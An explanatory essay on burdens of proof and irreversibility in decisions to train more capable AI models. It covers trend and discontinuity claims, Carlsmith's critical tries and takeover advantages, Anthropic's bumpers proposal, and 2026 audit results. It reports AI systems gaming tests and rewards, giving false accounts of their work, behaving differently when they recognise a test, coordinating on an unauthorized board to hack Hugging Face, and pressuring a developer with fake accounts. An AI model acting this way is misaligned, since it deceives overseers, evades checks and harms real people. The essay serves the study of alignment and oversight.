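# Precaution and the burden of proof when AI alignment errors may be irreversible

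## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Companies that build large AI models regularly decide whether to train a more capable one. So far no model has caused a catastrophe, and newer models behave better than older ones on several measures. Some researchers take this record as support for going ahead. Others reply that a much more capable model could fail in a way nobody has yet observed, and that the failure might be an irreversible error, one after which people cannot restore their earlier position or try again.

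In the simplest case, a developer has several generations of well-behaved models and must decide whether to build one that is far more capable. The developer does not know whether the new model will behave as well, and cannot find out for certain without building it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the developer must show that the model will be safe or critics must show that it will be dangerous, and what should happen if neither can.

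### Two claims about capability and alignment

Capability is what a system can do. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. A system can easily have one without the other. A model that writes good code but also rigs the tests meant to check it is capable and, in that respect, badly aligned. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports this habit in the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7.

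A model's aims are hard to observe, so developers mostly measure its behavior. Leike prefers automated audits. An AI agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as one where the model under test faces shutdown unless it harms people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure available. By that measure, Claude models improved a good deal from Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, and models from OpenAI and Google improved at around the same time.

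An *alignment trend* is a pattern of this kind in measured alignment across successive, more capable models. The *trend claim* is that the observed trend will continue in models more capable than any yet tested. The opposing *discontinuity claim* is that alignment may fail beyond the tested range in ways earlier results do not reveal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of very capable AI for two decades, makes a strong version of the discontinuity claim in *The Problem* (2025). *The Problem* is about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. It argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence do not naturally appear in systems too weak to do much harm. A system can act docile while docility is convenient, which for a weak system may be nearly all the time. Such a system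 would behave well if it shared its developers' aims, but also if it did not and had nothing to gain by showing it. Developers would then first meet the real problems on a *critical try*, an action whose failure would remove the chance of another attempt.

One claim is worded with "will" and the other with "may", so someone can think the trend will probably hold and still accept that it might break. Leike is close to this position. He thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, but he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once models act in ways their developers cannot follow, he expects many current methods to stop working as they do now, and he calls that harder problem unsolved. He and MIRI disagree about how much to rely on the record so far.

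### Why capability need not bring good aims, and why it sometimes seems to

A system's capability need not determine its goals, because skill at finding the means to an end can serve almost any end. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent could pursue almost any ultimate aim however intelligent it is. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and a footnote says that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Readers often mistake it for a stronger claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces an ambiguity in the literature between the claim that an intelligent system *could* have almost any goal and the claim that it is about as *likely* to have one goal as another. The first, weaker claim is enough to answer the view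 that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be benevolent, but it does not establish how likely the next model is to have bad aims.

The way developers make models gives some reason for optimism. Current language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) points out that doing this well involves producing realistic dialogue and stories with believable people. It proposes that a model thereby learns to simulate many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If this is right, capability and alignment could well rise together, because a model that predicts people better should also have a fuller grasp of how a decent, honest assistant would act, which later training can draw on. It is much less clear how far this applies to a model whose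 abilities go well beyond anything in human writing.

The relationship between reasoning ability and truthfulness varies across language models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares scores on a test of commonsense reasoning with scores on a test of truthfulness. Across eight models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation was −0.989, so models that reasoned better were less truthful. Among models above 7 billion parameters from several other families, the correlation was above +0.78. Extrapolating from the Pythia results would have wrongly predicted that larger models would be steadily less truthful. The trend changed for the better in this case, but that offers little assurance that a favorable trend could not reverse.

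Larger models have also behaved worse than smaller ones in one model family and better in another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents break rules when under pressure to hit a performance target. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, 12.5% of cases went from safe with the smaller model to unsafe with the larger. In the Qwen3.6 family, 16.2% went from unsafe to safe, and only 1.2% got worse. The proposed explanation is that extra capability strengthens whichever consideration already dominates a model's planning, so a model that prioritizes the target gets better at gaming it, while one that prioritizes the rules gets better at recognizing which shortcuts would break them.

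A model's training may matter more than its size in determining whether it continues misaligned behavior. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests of how often models decline to continue a misaligned course of action already under way. The older Claude 3 Haiku declined about 58% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 94%. Release date predicted the results better than scale did. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined about 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger and older Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the paper tentatively attributes this to more recent safety training. The same models seldom acknowledged that anything had gone wrong earlier. Claude 4.5 Opus did so most often, about 48% of the time, and most models were below 10%.

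If the improvement comes largely from what developers have learned to do in training, then anyone who expects the trend to continue has to assume that those methods will keep working on more capable models.

### Three things called "burden of proof"

People on both sides often say that the burden of proof lies with the other side. The phrase has at least three meanings, and lawyers have had the most practice in telling them apart. Prakken and Sartor (2009) use a murder trial to distinguish them in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*.

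When the prosecution brings evidence that a defendant killed someone and meant to, the defendant may plead self-defence. The defence must supply some evidence beyond the defendant's word, though not much, before the court will consider the plea. This duty is the *burden of production*. Once the defence has met it, the prosecution must convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not in self-defence, or it loses. This second duty is the *burden of persuasion*, and it determines what the court does when neither side has proved the point.

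Meanwhile, each side keeps assessing whether it would lose if the trial stopped now. If the evidence of self-defence looks good, the prosecution needs to answer it, and if that answer is strong, the defence needs to reply. Prakken and Sartor call this the *tactical burden*. No law assigns it, and it can shift between the sides any number of times, whereas the burden of persuasion stays where the law has put it.

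Debates about AI constantly create tactical burdens. When a critic describes a way in which a model could deceive its testers, the developer's defenders need a reply, and once they give one, the critic needs another. Lacking a reply at a given moment does not settle whether the developer should stop building or carry on. That depends on who had to supply evidence in the first place and what happens if the evidence falls short. For this kind of decision, the useful definition of *burden of proof* therefore joins the two burdens that the law assigns. It is the duty to supply evidence, with the decision going against whoever fails to supply it.

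The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden, and the *default* is what happens when neither side has proved its case. In the murder trial, the burden is on the prosecution, the standard is "beyond reasonable doubt", and the default is acquittal. Jurors who think the defendant probably committed murder, but who have a reasonable doubt about whether the killing was self-defence, must acquit even though nobody has shown that the defendant is innocent.

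A high standard of proof does not by itself determine who has to provide the evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows this with a lawsuit in which either party can produce an undisputed videotape of the event, and both expect the court to find for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. If nobody does, the court can infer that the tape would have hurt the defendant, who would otherwise have played it. The inference is equally good whether the court demands 1% confidence or 99%. So a demand for very strong evidence about a new AI model still leaves open who must provide it.

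Courts need all these rules because they cannot decline to decide. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that when the evidence is thin or contradictory, a judge applies the burden of proof, which determines who bears the consequences of an unproven fact. A developer is in the same position, since at any given time it is either building the model or not building it. But a judge knows before the trial begins which side loses if the evidence falls short, while much of the disagreement over AI is about what that default should be. Precautionary principles, a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before the harm is scientifically established, are among the attempts to supply a default.

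### Where the main parties stand

MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. Its research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He opposes a pause but wants the industry to slow down.

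A third view is that delay is deadly. About 170,000 people already die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Many people hold positions between these. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned, but says alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Still, it doubts that a pause is feasible or that governments would use one well.

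Part of the disagreement is about defaults. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build, so his default is to keep building until something changes his mind. MIRI thinks building should not go ahead until the field understands far more than it does now. Given the same inconclusive evidence, Amodei would continue more slowly, while MIRI would still call for a halt.

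Part of the disagreement is about how much proof is needed. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) attributes the split among experts to this difference. Some want concrete, direct proof of catastrophe before they worry, while others, including Nielsen, find scenarios and simple models compelling enough. He compares the situation to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Decades of better models and observations eventually settled that dispute, but a developer deciding about its next model may not have that long.

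### A running example

An invented case makes it possible to put numbers on these disagreements. It is an illustration only, and its figures describe no real company.

A developer runs the same audit on every generation of its models. The tests give a model a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as deceiving the people who oversee it or disabling a safeguard. The first generation committed serious misconduct in 8% of the tests, the second in 4%, the third in 2% and the fourth in 1%. The developer could now build a fifth model, capable enough that people might not be able to stop it if it were misaligned. The developer can build it now, wait a year, or never build it.

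Misconduct in audits has halved with each generation, from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%, so the simplest version of the trend claim predicts an audit score of 0.5% for the fifth model. The developer also needs to know how likely that model is to be misaligned in a way that would matter once nobody could stop it, and the audit scores don't measure that probability. Someone who accepts the discontinuity claim can agree that all four results are accurate and still doubt that they provide much evidence about the fifth model.

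Suppose everyone agrees on the audit results and nobody can prove anything further. If the default is to proceed, training starts tomorrow. If the default is to wait, the developer has a year to look for better evidence and can still choose to proceed or to abandon the model, but loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. If the default is never to proceed, the developer gives up those benefits permanently unless it can produce evidence that meets the standard.

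## Deciding whether an alignment error could be undone

Much of the case for holding back a model like the hypothetical developer's fifth one depends on a mistake being irreversible. If the developer could build the model, see it misbehave and shut it off, the mistake would cost money and perhaps do some damage, but the developer could try again. A reviewer can investigate whether a mistake could be undone, though people on both sides tend to assume the answer.

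### What counts as irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Building a model today and not building it today are both irreversible in this sense, so this meaning of the word can't help anyone choose between them.

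Sunstein, a legal scholar, finds two more useful meanings in arguments about the environment. The first is the loss of flexibility. A government that leaves a virgin redwood forest standing can still cut it down later, but one that lets loggers clear it can't undo the decision when it learns what the forest was worth. The gain from keeping such a choice open is called its option value. The second meaning is the loss of something irreplaceable. People who object to the extinction of tigers see the loss as large, but also as one that no payment would make up for, because tigers are a different kind of thing from money. Sunstein thinks the first meaning supports spending extra on precautions. The second doesn't favor any particular policy, but it affects how people should think about the loss.

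A misaligned AI system that killed everyone would cause both kinds of loss. If it took control but left people alive and comfortable, they might mainly lose flexibility, since they could discover the mistake but would have no way to correct it.

Reversibility is also often a matter of degree. Lost forests can grow back, but restoring them is expensive and takes many years, so Sunstein suggests asking what reversal would cost instead of whether it is possible. A harm can also be permanent without being important. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people don't take special precautions against it. And every option in a decision may carry irreversible losses. Burning less coal may mean relying more on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. In the case of AI, the deaths that a delayed model would have prevented are permanent too.

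### Critical tries

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, has examined the common claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He points out that any action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if acting on it would be disastrous were it false. For example, someone who sips from a new bottle of water, wrongly assuming it isn't poisoned, will die before they can learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. So the lack of a second chance doesn't make an action reckless unless failure is also reasonably likely.

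People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. Carlsmith's explanation is that they first work in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to teach them what they need. He thinks much of the fear about critical tries in AI is really the fear that no safe setting will be similar enough. That is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

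Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point when AI systems get a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A takeover attempt before then would fail, but afterwards people are safe only as long as the systems don't attempt one, which depends on the systems' motives. People won't necessarily know when they have reached this point, and getting through it once doesn't rule out a later test with a still more powerful system.

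The simplest version is a *unilateral* advantage, where one AI agent could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this and should try to. That would require keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single agent, for instance by spreading AI-driven power widely and continually improving defenses. This is much harder if an agent can rapidly copy or improve itself, or if it starts out far ahead. If prevention fails, an attempt by that one agent to take over is enough to cause disaster.

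A group of agents has a *coordination* advantage if they are able to work together and could take over by doing so. This is harder to avoid than a unilateral advantage, partly because guarding against the unilateral kind may require other powerful systems. The best defense against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent system, and the same may be true of supervising an assistant whose work no human can follow. The defenders could then have enough combined power to win if they all changed sides. People can rely less on such defenders by using simpler tools with properties they can check. They can also try to deny the agents private channels of communication, though Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents. A coordination advantage ends in disaster only if all the agents in the group try to take over and coordinate to do it.

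Agents have a *short-term correlation* advantage if humans would lose control when enough of them sought power within a short period, even with no agreement among them. Cutting off their communication doesn't remove this advantage. They are unlikely to all choose the same moment by chance, but a war, a natural disaster, or the sight of one agent making an attempt could create a good moment for many of them at once. Carlsmith considers this advantage harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, although it leads to disaster only if the agents act within that short period.

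With a *long-term correlation* advantage, the agents' attempts could add up to disaster even if they were spread over a much longer period. This kind of advantage is easier to prevent than the short-term kind. If one agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another does the same elsewhere six months later, people have much more time to deal with the first escape than if the second came within days.

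So evidence about one model is not always enough for a reviewer. The hypothetical developer might show convincingly that its fifth model couldn't overpower the world alone, without showing what would happen if that model were one of many in charge of important systems.

### How a way back can fail

Even a well-planned way of correcting mistakes may fail when someone needs it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, collects examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI). His first is Viking 1, a NASA lander that reached Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including any to repair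 the damage. The radio link had made many errors correctable, but an error in the link itself could only be fixed in person, and nobody could reach the lander.

His second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with the probe 330 days into the flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics extremely well and had experience from earlier probes, but tests on the ground couldn't reproduce those eleven months exactly.

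The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 using what it had learned in the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, enough time for France to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses this case to answer people who say that developers will have many chances to learn because AI progress is gradual. An army also crosses a border gradually, one battalion after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defenses between the first battalion and the second. It could try something else the day after losing a soldier or a skirmish, but not after losing the war.

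Developers face a similar difficulty because they must apply what they learn from weak systems to ones that could kill everyone, as MIRI also argues. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. Someone who would steal the billion may still repay the ten dollars, because they can tell that only the larger sum is worth stealing.

Since Yudkowsky chose three failures, his examples can't show how often projects with a single chance go wrong. One commenter on the essay points out that Germany also had a single chance in 1940, and its plan worked. Yudkowsky's examples do show that a repair mechanism, sound physics or long experience can be real and useful and still leave a project with only one chance. If the invented developer answers a question about reversibility by pointing to an off switch, the reviewer still has to ask what could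 break the switch.

### Whether earlier failures teach enough

Yudkowsky has argued for years that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, accepts this. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from that point to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments, and from trial and error generally.

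In the irretrievability essay, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems teach something. NASA learned a great deal from previous probes, he writes, and would have failed much sooner without that knowledge, but it hadn't learned enough to get this particular probe to Mars.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, once complained that talk of a first critical try downplays what people can learn from tries that aren't critical. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he restates his position that there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker AI systems can substantially reduce it. This work includes alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting the weaker systems to do useful research. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the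 weaker systems are to the stronger ones in the ways that matter. Marks complains that Yudkowsky seldom engages with the most plausible reasons for expecting such preparation to work.

All three accept that there will be critical tries and that people can learn something beforehand. They disagree about whether people will learn enough. Another commenter illustrates the confusion with an example in which Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Bob explains that paintings bring in money, which doesn't answer her question.

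Cubesats, very small satellites made from standard parts, often by university students, give some idea of how much earlier attempts can help. According to a commenter on the essay who used to be an aerospace engineer, about half of the cubesats launched up to 2009 never made contact or went silent within days, but the failure rate later fell to around 20%. The commenter credits much of this improvement to companies launching many copies of the same design, and to newer teams buying components that had already flown. This is evidence that experience helps, but mostly experience with nearly identical hardware. Anyone using it to support the fifth model would have to show that the fourth model is similar to the fifth in the relevant ways.

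A small step from one system to the next doesn't guarantee this similarity. Suppose someone fears that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. As one commenter argues, it doesn't help to test a bomb a tenth as big, then one a fifth as big, and so on. Each success shows only that the smaller bomb was safe. A developer who relies on gradual progress needs to explain how earlier steps would reveal problems that might arise later. Marks offered one possible explanation in his original complaint: AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it. If so, developers would catch some clumsy attempts and could learn from them. Those lessons might not apply to the case MIRI fears, a model that acts docile until it no longer needs to.

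Another commenter separates the words "first" and "critical". A try is more of a first the more it differs from everything people have done before. Putting the first rocket into orbit was very much a first, but sending a new crew to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that made the trip safely is hardly one. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable. A developer can therefore make a dangerous try less of a first by running realistic tests in very similar conditions, or less critical by adding monitoring and backups to limit the damage from a failure. Realistic testing is harder with AI than with rockets, because an AI might recognize a test and behave differently during it.

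The same commenter expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. At least one failure can then be likely even if each try will probably succeed. If each try has a two-thirds chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that two tries both succeed is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance of at least one failure is 5/9, about 56%. The two-thirds is the commenter's guess, and the tries may well not be independent. For example, if people learned a lot from the first success, the second try would have a better than two-thirds chance.

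### Catching misalignment and starting again

A developer might accept that it can't predict whether an attempt at alignment will work, and concentrate on detecting failures. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this for early AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields.

Developers would train a model in the usual way and audit it at several points with many different methods, including tools for examining its internal workings. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once the model seemed well aligned, they would start to use it while monitoring it for warning signs they had missed. Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. When Claude 3.7 was only partly trained, Anthropic found through testing that it had a habit of gaming coding tasks, and partly corrected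 this by changing the training.

The proposal depends on two predictions: that developers should usually reach a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model should very probably be aligned. The second is harder to trust, because whenever developers discard a model that failed the checks and keep one that passed, they favor aligned models, but also misaligned ones that the checks can't catch. Anthropic says that with a full set of excellent checks, a developer might be able to repeat this process thousands of times without making the checks much less reliable. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could produce a misaligned model that passes.

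The share of passing models that are misaligned also depends on how often training succeeds. Suppose the invented developer has six independent checks, each of which catches a misaligned model half the time, and that aligned models always pass. A misaligned model then has a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, 6,400 attempts would yield 3,200 aligned models and 3,200 misaligned ones. Fifty of the misaligned models would pass, making up about 1.5% of all the models that passed. If one attempt in a hundred produced an aligned model, there would be 64 aligned models and 6,336 misaligned ones. Ninety-nine of the misaligned models would pass, making up about 61% of all the models that passed, even though the checks are the same.

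A long series of failed attempts is therefore a bad sign even if the last attempt passes every check. The calculation also assumes that the six checks fail independently. A model that recognized when it was being tested might get past several at once, which would make both cases worse. Anthropic wants researchers to look for such weaknesses by deliberately building misaligned models that are as hard to catch as possible. If one gets through, the checks need work, but catching them all is only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers will have tried only some of the many ways a model can be misaligned.

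Going back to an earlier stage of training takes time and money, and the developer has to be willing to spend both while its competitors carry on. The warning also has to come before the harm is irreversible. Anthropic expects both of the proposal's main assumptions to start failing with systems that are substantially better than humans at reasoning. Such systems may be harder to align with existing methods, and may find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of. Anthropic hopes that earlier, well-aligned systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. This is a serious limitation for the invented developer, because its fifth model might be impossible for people to stop and may be just beyond the range for which Anthropic designed the method.

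### Losing control a little at a time

The dangers discussed so far mostly involve one or more models doing something drastic. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this risk *decisive*, meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event leads to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. She contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, where many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

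Her main illustration is an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated media have made it hard to know what to believe, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices have become easy targets for criminals. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and markets crash. A healthier society might have coped with the attack, but people in this one no longer trust their institutions or each other and can't organize a recovery.

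This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how likely such a collapse is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how trouble could spread widely, but it is a weaker reason to think nobody could ever recover, since the world did recover from much of the pandemic's disruption.

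Reviewing one model at a time can miss accumulative risk, because each release might be fairly easy to undo while the combined effect of a hundred releases is not. Carlsmith's long-term correlation advantage is similar in that no single event need be fatal, but it involves AI systems seeking power, which Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh favors central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she wants separate bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble building up across the banking system. She leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie, so those bodies would have to work that out.

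### Questions for a reviewer

The first question is whether the developer could withdraw the model. That is easiest while the only copies are on the developer's own machines. Once other people have copies, the developer can stop offering the model but can't make them delete it. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive as hospitals, companies and governments come to depend on the model, so the developer should estimate how disruptive it would be after a month of use and after a year. The Viking 1 case is a reason to check also whether the model could damage or interfere with the means of shutting it down. Being unable to withdraw a model isn't always a catastrophe, however. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI-based computer virus that people could get rid of only by searching every reasonably powerful computer on the planet, but that they might live with as they do with other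 persistent nuisances.

The reviewer should next ask whether anyone would notice a failure in time. The developer should estimate the total time needed to detect a problem, understand it and respond, and compare that with how long the model would need to do irreversible harm. For example, if the invented developer audited its fifth model once a month and the model could copy itself to outside computers in a day, the audits would not protect against an escape. The French planners made a similar comparison for the Ardennes and got both of the times wrong, so the reviewer should ask how the answer would change if the model were several times faster than expected. For accumulative harm, the reviewer also needs to know whether anyone is monitoring the combined effect of many systems, because the developer's own monitoring probably won't show it.

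Someone must also be able to act on the warning. The reviewer should ask who has the authority to stop the model, and whether they could do it without relying on other AI systems that might fail at the same time. Those people must also be willing to use that authority. One commenter suggested that better tools for reading a model's internal workings could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one, but another replied that the company would keep going for fear that a rival would catch up. If the company commits in advance to which findings would stop the work and who would decide, a reviewer has something to check.

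The last question is at which step the choice stops being reversible. The invented developer might train its fifth model on isolated machines, test it there, use it for the company's own research, release it to the public, and eventually let it design a sixth. The developer can probably delete the model during the early steps if the isolation holds, but it may be too late by the public release. A misaligned model doing research inside the company could sabotage safety work or influence the design of its successor, and Anthropic warns that people might not notice such sabotage or be able to undo it. The developer therefore needs its evidence before it uses the model for research. If nobody can tell which step is the last reversible one, the reviewer has to treat the earliest plausible candidate as the critical try or accept the risk of passing the last reversible step without knowing.

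## Reading what past alignment results show about more capable models

Before taking the last step it can reverse, a developer has to judge a new model largely from how older, weaker models behaved. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Audit scores mostly improved, but models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability.

### Audit results across model generations

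Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively) describes its automated audit, the kind of test that Leike prefers. Each model goes through about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The investigating model can invent users, supply tools, rewind a conversation and insert harmful replies as if the tested model had given them. Some sessions run on real computers isolated from the outside world. The judge scores each session on several dozen kinds of behavior, such as helping with fraud or acting without a required human approval. The scores depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

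By this measure, Claude models improved during 2026, though not steadily. In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. In July, it described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date. The more capable Mythos 5.1 followed in September and did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also measured how often models misbehaved during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. On a shared set of tasks, Opus 4.6 gave a clearly false account of its own work in 0.59% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.18%. On a large family of coding tasks, earlier models cheated and earned a reward for it in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes, compared with about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Attempts to cheat were much more common. Anthropic flagged them in roughly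 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that recent models shared, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end.

Some results went the other way. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to and the harm seemed low. When Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos 5.1 also had the highest success rate of any model the company had released, about 22% in its best setting on one benchmark. This measures ability, since the model was following instructions, but a good audit result is weaker evidence when the model is better at concealment.

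The same system card contains a small example of tests on weaker models failing to show what a stronger one would do. Some of the tasks that Anthropic used to train models to operate a computer accidentally rewarded them for guessing passwords. Anthropic had checked new tasks for such flaws, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the tricks that Mythos 5.1 found. After a closer look, it concluded that about half of these tasks either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed them from future training until it could improve them.

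### Whether the models could tell they were in a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave well only for that reason. Anthropic looks for this with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In one session, a simulated user became heavily dependent on an early version of Mythos 5.1 over many imagined months. The model handled this well, declining to make the user's major decisions and pointing them back toward friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the tools' translations of the model's internal activity repeatedly referred to an exercise that somebody was scoring.

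In Anthropic's audits, it has become more common for a model to internally treat the situation as a test and for this to appear to influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, collects the figures from Anthropic's system cards. This happened in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

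Models that believe they are being tested wouldn't necessarily behave worse in real use. Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 thought a situation was fake and took an unauthorized action, so believing in a test can also make a model look worse than it is. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that this belief had only modest effects on behavior. But as cheema complains, the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction for Mythos 5.2, so a reviewer can't correct the audit scores for it.

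OpenAI has the same difficulty. It calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model but acknowledges in the system card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, an outside group that tested Astra, found little misbehavior. But Astra recognized tests so often that Apollo didn't count the result as substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned, according to Transformer, an AI news publication.

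### Failures that the audits missed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when many of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside investigators spend a total of six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, even though each was running in a separate environment (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents put much of their effort into getting the test's scoring system to accept answers they had reached by cheating.

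An audit of one model at a time could easily miss this kind of behavior, because it depended on many agents working together. Anthropic lists such situations among the blind spots of its own audit, in which the investigator model has to play all the other agents. But people survived this failure and could study it. OpenAI used it to build a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a big improvement on a known problem, but GPT-6 Astra often recognizes tests.

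The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, while testing Mythos 5's hacking ability. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

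Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. To find out how far this explained its behavior, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated copies of the original test. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for thinking the people weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing is real.

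Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. The results alone fit either explanation. An improvement from training should carry over at least partly to real use, while one from test awareness might disappear there.

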